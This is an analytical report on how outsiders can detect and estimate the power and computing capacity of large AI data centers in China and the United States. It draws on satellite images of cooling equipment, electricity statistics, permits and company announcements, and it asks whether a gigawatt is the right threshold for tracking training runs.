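The chillers at Ulanqab were visible in a February image, about five months before Epoch AI thinks the first building started up. An analyst with that image could have estimated the buildings' power before they had any effect on electricity statistics. The images are less informative about when the buildings started up, since nobody outside saw the machines come on. The operating dates assume that fitting out took three months, and if it took six, they would all be too early.

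Epoch AI has better evidence of operation at Huawei's Horinger campus, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Land clearing began in three zones on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By February 2025, one building was structurally complete and another almost was. The campus then grew as follows.

| Date of evidence | What the images showed | IT power in operation (MW) |
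|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, with colored traces on some cooling-tower fans | 42 |
| March 5, 2026 | Vapor above Building 1's towers but not Building 4's, where a crane was still standing | 42 |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, with colored fan traces and cars parked in front | 87 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, with colored traces on some fans | 170 |

The colored traces appear because a satellite's sensor records different colors at slightly different moments. A turning fan blade moves between recordings, so each color shows it in a different position in the combined image. Vapor above a cooling tower is also evidence that the equipment is running, but it is easiest to see in cold or humid air, so a tower without visible vapor on a dry summer day could still be working.

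For the next stages, Epoch AI relies partly on documents and past construction times. A local government notice indicated that Building 2 had passed its completion check around September 23, 2026. If fitting out takes three months, the building would start operating in late December and bring the campus to 216 MW. Building 6 should raise the total to 351 MW in early 2028.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. In an August image, one northern building had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. An analyst who considered only size and shape, and not cooling equipment,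 would have counted them with the rest.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the four buildings with dense cooling can support 286 MW of IT power. The database figure of 170 MW is lower because one of these buildings is not yet running and because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. Epoch AI takes that share from a published report because satellite images cannot show empty racks. Without this correction, the three running buildings would total about 224 MW.

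Both companies launched these projects with public ceremonies, so the two histories are evidence that outsiders can measure a campus they know about, but not that they can find one nobody has announced.

### Comparing announcements with images

Estimates often start from companies' own statements, and the Federation of American Scientists study checked some of these statements against images of two sites.

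One was a 100 MW data center that the Emirati company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On October 15, 2024, Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported the claim by showing the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On April 21, 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. Workers still seemed to be laying concrete in images from May 28 and June 10, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone.

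The other site was Colossus, the older Memphis data center of Musk's company, then called xAI. The local utility had published a satellite image that labeled two substations there as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the study's author inferred that it had the same capacity. This was broadly consistent with the utility's plan to supply another 150 MW from a new substation. The inference worked because the utility had labeled a similar substation next door, and such labels would be available for few Chinese campuses.

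The study also describes how aerial photographs revealed extra gas turbines at Colossus. In 2024 it seemed xAI might get permits for 15 temporary turbines, but the photographs, taken in spring 2025, showed 35. The company began removing some after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Epoch AI's estimates of the site's power from its cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW against a published figure of 300 MW.

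Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images of the newer Colossus 2 showed only about 350 MW of cooling when the company was describing the site as a gigawatt cluster. The claimed capacity was almost three times that figure, a gap well outside the model's usual error. Epoch AI's later figure of 946 MW for June 2026 suggests that the claim was several months early.

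In most of these cases a company claimed to have built more than it had. A government hiding a campus would want to appear to have built less, so the turbines at Colossus are the closer parallel. There was more equipment on the ground than the paperwork allowed, and observers could count it from above, although they already knew exactly where to look.

The Federation of American Scientists study finds satellite images more useful for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes on the outside. Before the roof goes on, an analyst may also be able to tell from the foundations where the rows of racks will go. At Ulanqab, the first five buildings took about a year each from land clearing to operation. A secretive builder working at that pace would have to avoid notice, or have a convincing explanation, for about a year before the first chip ran.

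### Buildings with little visible cooling

Amazon's standard data centers are a clear problem for this view. Epoch AI says they have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. The buildings' cooling is hard to analyze from above, and Epoch AI's model does not cover it.

The missing fans make an Amazon campus harder to measure, but Epoch AI can still recognize the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana that they had already identified. An image of the Mississippi site in the Federation of American Scientists study shows rows of backup generators beside the halls.

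A Chinese builder could use a similar cooling design in a building unlike any known one, leaving analysts with no earlier example to compare it with. The site might also lack generators. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. A builder could spread the chips out, but that would require more buildings and make an already large campus larger.

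The Sugon 8000 cluster in Zhengzhou, in central China, poses the reverse problem because it packs many chips into a small space. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, a report for the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes it as China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI processor cards. A reporter who visited in late August found it in a reddish-brown building beside a lake, in a hall of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third the size of a soccer field.

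Such a density is plausible. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks takes up about two-thirds of a square meter, so 100,000 chips would fill roughly 1,400 racks and cover a little over 900 square meters. That leaves more than half the hall for aisles and other equipment. Li doesn't give the cluster's power, but if each card used as much power as an H100, the total would be about 130 MW, or 65 kilowatts per square meter of floor. At that density, the computing equipment for a full gigawatt would fit into about 15,000 square meters, the size of an ordinary large warehouse.

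Floor area is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a building contains. An analyst who searched China only for sprawling campuses like those in the United States could miss a compact one. But the cooling equipment cannot shrink in the same way. The Sugon cluster uses phase-change immersion cooling, in which a liquid surrounds the chips and boils as it absorbs their heat. The vapor then gives up the heat to another cooling loop and condenses back into liquid. Staff told the reporter that almost all the electricity goes into computing rather than cooling. Even if that is true, the electricity used for computing turns into heat that has to leave the building.

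The cluster would need four or five cooling towers like Google's in Omaha, or equivalent equipment, to remove 130 MW of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. They regard an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building as a sign that something unusual is inside, even at 10 MW. A gigawatt building might look like a warehouse, but its 33 towers would distinguish it from one.

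### Where a gigawatt of heat can go

A builder who did without rows of cooling towers or chillers would have to send the heat somewhere else, and only a few places can absorb a gigawatt.

The simplest way to cool the campus is with outside air. If the air warms by 15°C as it passes through the buildings, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 55,000 cubic meters of air per second. At five meters per second, that air needs 11,000 square meters of openings to enter and about as much again to leave. Each of these areas is larger than a soccer field. Openings in the walls are hard to see from directly above, but commercial satellites can also photograph a site at an angle, which could reveal many more vents than a warehouse needs.

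Evaporating water carries away a lot of heat per kilogram, so cooling towers are common. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would use about 400 kilograms of water a second, or some 35,000 cubic meters a day. That would meet the household needs of about 230,000 people using 150 liters a day each. Much of northern China is short of water, so a campus there would need either a conspicuous water supply or mostly dry cooling, which requires many more fans.

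Cooling with river water would be the least conspicuous option. Pumping 24 cubic meters of water a second through the site and returning it 10°C warmer would remove a gigawatt of heat without cooling towers. Many power stations on rivers and coasts already use this method. The Yangtze carries an average of about 14,000 cubic meters a second past the Three Gorges Dam, in the area where Patel imagined a gigawatt site. That much heat would warm the river as a whole by less than 0.02°C, but the water near the outlet would be noticeably warmer, and a thermal image might show it.

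The campus would still need intake and discharge structures, large pipes and a strong grid connection, but all of these would look normal next to a riverside power station. A coal plant that generates a gigawatt puts roughly as much heat into its cooling water as the campus would, and a closed plant could supply the channels and the substation. An analyst who relied on spotting cooling towers and chillers could overlook a data center there. Satellite images would still show the new halls, but the analyst could not tell from the roofs alone whether they held computers or the power company's equipment.

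## The view that the hard part is telling which campus matters

People who take the third view think outsiders can already find most of China's large AI sites, often just by reading about them. Developers and local governments publicize these projects to attract tenants, investors and staff. But outsiders cannot easily learn what happens inside the buildings.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing and policy, raised a version of this doubt in late 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, they argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because they reveal little about the number and type of chips at a site or how much power it consumes. The study agrees that images cannot show the chips, but argues that they can still independently confirm construction and visible equipment, and can support broad estimates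 of capacity.

The reply only partly answers the doubt about power. Analysts can work out how much power a site could use by counting its cooling towers, but actual consumption remains uncertain because an image may show that a fan is turning without showing how fast. They can work out the number of chips from the power only after deciding which chips the site uses. The two sides therefore disagree more about how useful the images are than about what they can show. The images are very useful for establishing whether a gigawatt campus exists, but less useful for determining what it is for.

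### The crowd of data centers in Ulanqab

An analyst might find many data centers in Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city where VNET has its campus, and still not know which one to worry about. Caixin Global reports that the city had attracted 84 data-center projects by the end of 2025, most of them for AI, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion). Electricity there costs about half as much as on the east coast. The air is dry and cool, and data takes only four milliseconds to reach Beijing, about 350 km away.

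This cluster is being built openly. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg story, describes cranes across the skyline, hundreds of construction workers buying lunch at a single intersection, and boulevards named after Apple and Huawei. Large projects also need national government approval before construction begins, so officials in Beijing should have a list of them.

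An outsider's list would be less useful because so many of the sites resemble one another, and the base rate of the kind being sought is low. Suppose an analyst wants to find one particular site among the 84 projects, and some sign, such as unusually heavy security, appears at 90% of sites of that kind and at 10% of ordinary ones. About eight ordinary sites would then show the sign, so a site that had it would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being the right one. If the site also showed a second, unrelated sign that was equally reliable, the chance would rise to about one in two.

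Crowding also makes it harder to measure each site. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, a substation beside a data hall may supply an unrelated neighbor. In a business park full of data centers, an analyst could attribute one company's power to another.

Epoch AI groups nearby buildings by who owns or operates the hardware, so the boundaries of a campus can depend on who rents it. If one company rented five 200 MW sites in different parts of Ulanqab and filled them with its own chips, they could together count as a gigawatt campus, even though nobody had built or announced one. Alibaba's cloud business already operates nearly half of the city's data centers, according to Caixin Global, and may have more computing there than the newer projects that have received most of the publicity.

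### Planned capacity and operating capacity

The largest of those newer projects is the Galaxy campus of Envision, a Chinese green-technology company. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported that the campus was complete and went into operation on August 6, 2026, with a planned total capacity of 2 GW. More than two months later, *Ulanqab emerges as AI computing hub* (Zhang, 2026) still described the 2 GW as a plan. Neither article gives the capacity in operation, so they do not establish that China had a working 2 GW campus.

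Zhang's figure for the campus's annual electricity use, 17.5 TWh, does not help, because it is just 2 GW multiplied by the hours in a year. The same article puts the site's computing power at up to "one million FLOPS", or calculations per second, which is far less than a phone can do. The writer may have confused this with the million AI processors that the campus is meant to hold. Dividing 2 GW among a million processors gives 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. That is a reasonable amount, so the planned power and processor count are consistent with each other.

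DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is also building in Ulanqab. Global Times cites a Bloomberg report that the company wants to add 1 GW of computing there, and notes that DeepSeek had advertised for a data-center engineer in the city. TechNode, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, as fast as Huawei can make them. If each chip used as much power as an Nvidia H100, they would need about 210 MW, so most of the gigawatt would still be for later stages. (Caixin Global lists DeepSeek among the companies that have already built in the city, but the other reports describe its site as planned or under construction.)

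| Campus | Planned capacity | Capacity in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 2 GW | Open since August 2026, amount not published |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | About 1 GW | None reported |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 700 MW of IT power | 221 MW of IT power (estimate) |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW of IT power | 169 MW of IT power (estimate) |

The three Ulanqab campuses are planned to total about 3.7 GW, but Epoch AI could identify only an estimated 221 MW of that in operation. Local electricity statistics imply that all of Ulanqab's data centers together used an average of about 0.9 GW in the first half of 2026, before Envision's campus opened, which is about as much as one gigawatt campus.

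The $74 billion investment total gives another rough check. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion goes to land, buildings and utilities and the rest to servers and networks. At those prices, the investment would pay for about 2 GW with servers and networks or 6 GW without them. Chinese construction probably costs less, and Caixin Global does not say whether the total includes chips.

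Plans can also be much larger than what has been built. Epoch AI describes VNET's campus as part of a program to build 10 GW in three clusters by 2036, about 45 times what the campus now runs. But construction can be quick, so an analyst who dismissed every announcement as publicity would sometimes be wrong within a few months. Caixin Global reports that a modular data center, assembled from factory-made sections, can be ready in Ulanqab in 100 days. VNET's first buildings took about a year.

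### Computing capacity per megawatt

Computing capacity per megawatt varies about sixfold across Epoch AI's estimates for two Chinese campuses and two American ones.

| Campus | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Google, Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

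Zhangbei is in Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that the campus uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet American export rules for China. An H20 does about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but uses more than half as much power. Epoch AI thinks VNET's campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would give it nearly four times the computing capacity of Alibaba's campus with less than a third more IT power.

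Epoch AI inferred the chip type at both Chinese campuses, so the difference between their estimates depends largely on those inferences. The Zhangbei campus's estimate would rise from 32,000 to about 94,000 H100-equivalents if it had the same chips as VNET's, and VNET's would fall from 123,000 to about 42,000 if it had H20s. A wrong guess about the chip could change an estimate by a factor of about three, while Epoch AI's power estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4.

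The guess about the chip can in turn depend on a guess about who owns it, so an analyst who gets the owner wrong may also get the computing capacity wrong. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence of a site's hardware, it infers which chips the owner was probably buying a few months before the site opened. VNET is a landlord, so outsiders can learn little about the tenant from its name on the project. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as both owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus, but labels this "speculative". For Zhangbei, it is more confident that Alibaba owns the chips and calls it the "likely" user.

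H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of chips' usefulness because they count only arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. A chip generating text for users often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and an H20 can read its memory slightly faster than an H100 can. The figure of 32,000 H100-equivalents may therefore understate Zhangbei's usefulness for running models.

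Computing capacity can also grow much faster than power. Epoch AI expects IT power at Google's Omaha site to increase by two thirds, from 237 to 395 MW, by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity becomes 4.5 times as large. Newer chips account for most of the growth in computing capacity. Satellite images would show the new cooling equipment, but not workers replacing old chips with better ones inside a finished hall.

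### Half-filled buildings and idle chips

A large data center may also contain few chips, or chips that are mostly idle. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, blames local governments in western China for subsidizing more data centers than they could fill. It reports that some sites use 20–30% of their capacity, against a national target of at least 60%. The central government has responded by barring new large data centers in cities where existing ones run below 50%.

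These reports concern western China in general, and Ulanqab may be different. Caixin Global reports that demand there rose so fast in late 2023 that Alibaba's buildings ran out of room. Epoch AI assumes that 76% of the racks at Huawei's Horinger campus are in use, which also suggests that the better-placed clusters are fairly full. But The Star warns of overcapacity in the same part of the country, and filling a newly finished campus with tenants could take years.

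Campuses built for the same amount of IT power can differ about 25-fold in computing capacity, depending on the type of chip and the share of racks in use. A one-gigawatt campus would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if it were full and had Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power. It would have about 47,000 if it were a quarter full and had Zhangbei's ratio. The halls and cooling equipment could be the same in both cases.

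Careful observers can narrow that range a little. In a December 2025 image of Zhangbei, Epoch AI noticed snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two of the buildings. Those chillers were probably off, because warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow. Epoch AI still expected these buildings and a third to be ready by January 3, 2026, so it doubled its estimate of the site's operating power from 85 to 169 MW. Half of the current estimate therefore depends on an expected completion date that no later high-resolution image has confirmed.

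Thermal images could show more. The Federation of American Scientists study cites HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 meters. That should be fine enough to show whether a row of chillers or a substation is warm. But the image would look the same whether a warm building held 100,000 old chips or 50,000 newer ones.

A campus with unused space can still pose a risk. If a government had enough chips, it could expand its computing quickly by installing them in buildings that already had power and cooling, without any new construction for analysts to see.

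### Training models and running them

Developers use AI chips mainly for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its internal values over a very large number of calculations, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. The purpose of a campus matters because one that handles inference for a popular chatbot indicates commercial success, while one that trains a new model may indicate what a country will be able to do next year.

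A campus's location is a rough guide to its use. China's national program to move computing west keeps work that needs instant answers in eastern cities and sends work that can tolerate a delay, such as training, to western ones. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that the industry is dividing in this way. VNET says its Ulanqab campus is designed for large language models and handles training-related requests.

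DeepSeek's plans do not fit the rule. TechNode reports that the company intends to use its 160,000 Huawei chips in Ulanqab for inference and has no current plans to train on them. An analyst who assumed that a site so far west was for training would have misread one of the country's most prominent projects. Overhead images would not show the difference, since both uses need the same halls, substations and chillers. Hourly electricity readings might help, because demand for inference rises and falls with the time of day, but outsiders do not have them.

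A site's stated purpose can also change, because many of the chips that developers use for inference can train models too. Training on all of them at once, however, requires fast connections between them, which are expensive to add later. Training and inference have become less distinct as well. In reinforcement learning, now a major stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating the attempts is inference, so a site like DeepSeek's could do much of the work of training even if it isn't suited to the rest.

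### Whether a gigawatt is the right threshold

Recent disclosures by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cast doubt on the assumption behind a search for gigawatt campuses, that sites of that size are the ones that matter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that the total includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

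How long a training run takes depends on the speed of the chips:

Time = number of operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

Utilization here is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, and 40% is typical. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus can do 2.43 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second on 221 MW of IT power. At the same ratio of operations to power, a campus with 1 GW of IT power could do 1.1 × 10²¹ per second. At 40% utilization, it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 227,000 seconds, or 2.6 days.

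A developer may prefer 16-bit calculations, which are more precise but usually run at half the speed. The table includes both precisions. Its last column shows a run fifteen times as large. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guesses that Anthropic will need a run of that size for a model it has delayed until January 2027.

| IT power | 10²⁶ operations, 8-bit | 10²⁶ operations, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, 16-bit |
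|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 2.6 days | 5.3 days | 79 days |
| 221 MW (VNET today) | 12 days | 24 days | 1 year |
| 100 MW | 26 days | 53 days | 2.2 years |
| 10 MW | 9 months | 1.4 years | 22 years |

A 100 MW site could therefore carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month or two. Zhangbei could do it in about 46 days at 8-bit precision, despite its weaker chips. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, China has had such sites since at least 2025, so finding its first gigawatt campus would not reveal when it became able to train a model on this scale.

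A gigawatt may still matter. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones may have used more. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese developer might need more operations for an equally capable model. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations would take a year at 221 MW but eleven weeks at 1 GW. A developer in a race would care about that difference, and runs of this size become practical at roughly a gigawatt with the chips at VNET's campus.

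The final training run is also a small part of a leading developer's computing spending. If VNET's campus lasted five years, a twelve-day run using all of it would account for about $55 million of its capital cost. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 180 such runs, many more than the company could plausibly have made. Most of the money must have gone to serving customers, testing ideas and training larger models.

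Testing ideas may be the most important use of a campus. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers need computing power for experiments to find out which of their ideas work. In Tadepalli's model, progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45, so ten times the computing for experiments would make the same researchers progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but they suggest that a large campus could speed up a country's AI development even if it never trained a record-breaking model.

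Over 90 days, a 2 GW campus with VNET's ratio could do almost 7 × 10²⁷ operations at 8 bits, enough for nearly 70 runs of the size Kaplan describes. A working multi-gigawatt site would therefore indicate a service with very many users, a major research program, or a training run well above 10²⁷ operations. An outsider would need other evidence to tell which, such as job advertisements, chip orders or a sudden increase in users of a Chinese model.

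The right threshold therefore depends on why someone is looking. A gigawatt is sensible for estimating how much computing China has, or for early warning of a crash program, but it is far too high for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs. Anthropic has suggested since June 2026 that American regulation should apply to large developers' models above 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of the threshold it previously supported. A 10 MW site with VNET's ratio could perform that many operations in 26 days at 8-bit precision. Koopmanschap and Barten think 10 MW is about the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect.

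## How data-center load shows up in the United States

Outsiders know of more large AI campuses in the United States than anywhere else. One possible reason is that American electricity use grows slowly, so a new gigawatt stands out. Another is that American developers leave a long record of permits, utility filings and public statements. National figures cannot separate the two explanations, but the Texas case helps because electricity demand there grew about as fast as China's in 2025.

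### A gigawatt against American totals

The United States used 4,216 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average load of 481 GW. EIA's November forecast has consumption growing 2.1% to 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 1.5% to 4,370 TWh in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (吳, 2026). *Powering Intelligence 2026* (EPRI, 2026), a study by the power industry's research institute, estimates that data centers use 4–5% of U.S. electricity. The table compares these quantities with the 8.76 TWh that a steady 1 GW load uses in a year.

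| Quantity | Size (TWh) | 1 GW campus as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| National consumption, 2026 | 4,306 | 0.2% |
| Consumption of all data centers | 172–215 | 4–5% |
| Growth in national consumption, 2026 | 90 | 10% |
| Growth in national consumption, 2027 | 64 | 14% |
| Growth in commercial consumption, 2026 | 56 | 16% |
| EIA's latest correction to the 2025 total | 21 | 42% |

At full load, one campus would account for about a tenth of American growth in 2026, compared with less than a fiftieth of Chinese growth in 2025. If it used 60–80% of its capacity, its share of American growth would be 6–8% in 2026 and 8–11% in 2027.

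EIA is still correcting its figures for 2025, which could make even a tenth of national growth hard to notice. In October it put that year's consumption at 4,195 TWh, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Consumo de energia nos EUA deve bater recordes em 2026 e 2027* (2026). The November figure was 21 TWh higher, equivalent to 2.4 GW of steady load, even though the year had ended ten months earlier. EIA's estimate for 2026 was 4,270 TWh in September, according to the Arizona Daily Star, and rose by 18 TWh in each of the next two months.

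Weather also affects consumption. The October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimates that consumption in the third quarter was 4% higher than a year earlier, partly because of a hot summer. Even in an average quarter, 4% is 42 TWh, or 19 GW of extra load for three months. Growth also differs depending on whether it is measured by generation or consumption. In the November edition, generation grows by 114 TWh in 2026, 24 TWh more than consumption does. Line losses and trade with Canada and Mexico can account for a gap of this size, but it equals the annual use of nearly three one-gigawatt campuses.

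An analyst with only these totals could not find a 1 GW campus in the United States either, even though the ratio is better than China's.

### The regions where data centers cluster

Smaller areas give a stronger signal. Six regions account for more than 80% of the growth in peak demand that American utilities and grid operators forecast through 2030, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consultancy Grid Strategies.

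In Indiana, a single campus may account for most of the growth in data-center load in 2026. S&P Global (2026) expects data centers' demand for grid power in the state to more than double that year, to 1.6 GW, a rise of at least 0.8 GW. Amazon's New Carlisle campus could draw about 1.2 GW at full capacity.

These state figures are estimates, not meter readings, and they can differ widely. S&P Global's forecast for Texas is 13.5 GW in 2026, but a July blog post by S&P Global (2026) gives 4 GW for ERCOT. ERCOT carries about 90% of the state's load, so the difference in area covered cannot explain a threefold gap. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of demand, and the higher one may be closer to capacity than to average use. Adding the estimates for Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Indiana to the higher Texas figure gives 28 GW before counting Virginia, while EPRI's share implies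 an average of 20–25 GW for the whole country.

The evidence is better for Virginia, where utilities report sales by type of customer. Annual commercial sales there rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). That adds 3.4 GW of average load over six years, or a little under 0.6 GW a year. One campus running steadily at 1 GW would equal about 21 months of growth in the state's commercial load.

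The increase also appears in the hourly load of the Dominion zone, the part of the mid-Atlantic grid that covers Virginia. Its summer peak rose by about 4.5 GW (23%) between 2019 and 2025, to 23.9 GW. Its winter peak rose by 7.9 GW (45%) in the six years to 2025–26, to 25.4 GW. Data centers run at a similar level all year and should raise both peaks by similar amounts, so the summer increase is the better guide to their effect. Electric heating and cold weather probably explain much of the additional winter increase.

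The sales figures support this reading. Dominion reported that its large data centers' average load in 2024 was 82% of their peak, a ratio called the load factor. At that ratio, 3.4 GW of extra average load would add about 4 GW to the peak, close to the summer increase. The match is only rough because the commercial sector also includes shops and offices.

Virginia's data show the industry's growth clearly, but they would not necessarily show a particular campus, because the Dominion zone has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. A gigawatt of new load there could come from one large site or ten ordinary ones. The same gigawatt would stand out more in the sales of a small utility with few data centers. Wilson and colleagues note that some small utilities expect their demand to double.

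### Growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic

ERCOT's load reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). This was 6% above the previous record, from August 2023. The year-over-year increase in peak load varied by month, from 5.4 GW in June 2026 (ERCOT, 2026) to 9.4 GW in July (ERCOT, 2026).

Weather causes much of that variation. The July 2025 peak, 81.7 GW, was almost 4 GW below the 2023 record, even though total demand in the first nine months of 2025 was the highest yet for that period, as EIA's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand with solar, wind, and batteries* (2025) reported. Weather could change a month's peak by as much as several new campuses would, so it could hide their growth in a mild month or be mistaken for it in a hot one.

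The next table compares forecasts from EIA's *We expect rapid electricity demand growth in Texas and the mid-Atlantic* (2025) with later figures. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, covers parts of 13 states and includes the Dominion zone.

| Area | Growth forecast in July 2025 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% in both 2025 and 2026 | 2.1% now expected for 2026 |
| ERCOT | 7% in 2025, 14% in 2026 | 5% in the first nine months of 2025; busiest week of summer 2026 up 10% on summer 2025 |
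| PJM | 3% in 2025, 4% in 2026 | Near-record demand in summer 2026 |

The national forecast for 2025 was about right. Reuters' *US power use to reach record highs in 2025 and 2026* (2025) puts 2024 consumption at 4,110 TWh. From that base, growth in 2025 was 2.1% using EIA's October total, or 2.6% using its November total if EIA has not also changed the 2024 figure.

Electricity demand in Texas has grown less than forecast. It rose by 5% to 372 TWh in the first nine months of 2025, according to Switchgear Magazine, and EIA still expected growth of 14% in 2026. Demand averaged 74.5 GW in the busiest week of summer 2026, a record that EIA (2026) links to sustained high temperatures. Even that week was only 10% above the busiest week of the previous summer, so growth of 14% over the whole year is unlikely. EIA builds ERCOT's and PJM's projections directly into its forecasts, so a grid operator's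 overestimate can end up in federal figures.

### Documents that identify a site

Researchers seldom find a campus by studying totals like these. Epoch AI usually starts with news reports and announcements, but a search for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park, Epoch's researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Once researchers have a rough location, public documents can supply the address, the owner and the size.

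| Record | What it can give | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit | Number and size of generators or turbines; often the address, owner and blueprints | Backup power may be well below the site's peak, and plans change |
| Tax agreement | Developer, site and promised investment | Describes a plan, which may be years from completion |
| Utility or grid filing | Power requested and expected date | The developer may never build |
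| Company statement | Power capacity, sometimes the number of chips | The company may exaggerate or give a target as a fact |
| Substation load data | Power taken from the grid | Leaves out on-site generation and may include other customers |

Air permits are especially useful because diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs a permit for its backup generators even if it takes all its everyday power from the grid. Epoch AI has also used a tax agreement for the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center and a list of new loads from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest.

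Documents help most where a site looks unusual. Meta's Prometheus site combines weatherproof tents, rented data centers and ordinary Meta buildings. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the site's computing capacity using land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment. An analyst looking only for large halls with pale roofs might have missed the tents.

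Texas officials are collecting more information about large loads. A 2025 state law imposed disclosure requirements on loads of 75 MW or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid. The audit covers power demand, generation plans, water use, public incentives and ownership, according to Seyfarth's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026). Regulators have since let ERCOT keep processing projects while it checks them, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If the state publishes the ownership records, they could be the most valuable part of the audit for anyone tracking AI, because images cannot show who owns a building.

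Public information about American data centers is incomplete. Some local governments do not put permits online, and companies that rent computing power often keep its location secret. A permit may show that Amazon or Oracle owns a building but not whose models run there.

### Six estimates and a load reading at Abilene

Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Crusoe is building for Oracle and OpenAI, is unusually well documented. Crusoe gave the campus's power capacity and number of chips in a 2024 report. Images show rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, as well as substations and gas turbines at the site's edge. Epoch AI's six estimates of the campus's total power range from 139 to 190 MW per building.

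One of the models behind them starts from the number of chips and is simple enough to work through by hand:

IT power = number of chips × power per chip × 1.74

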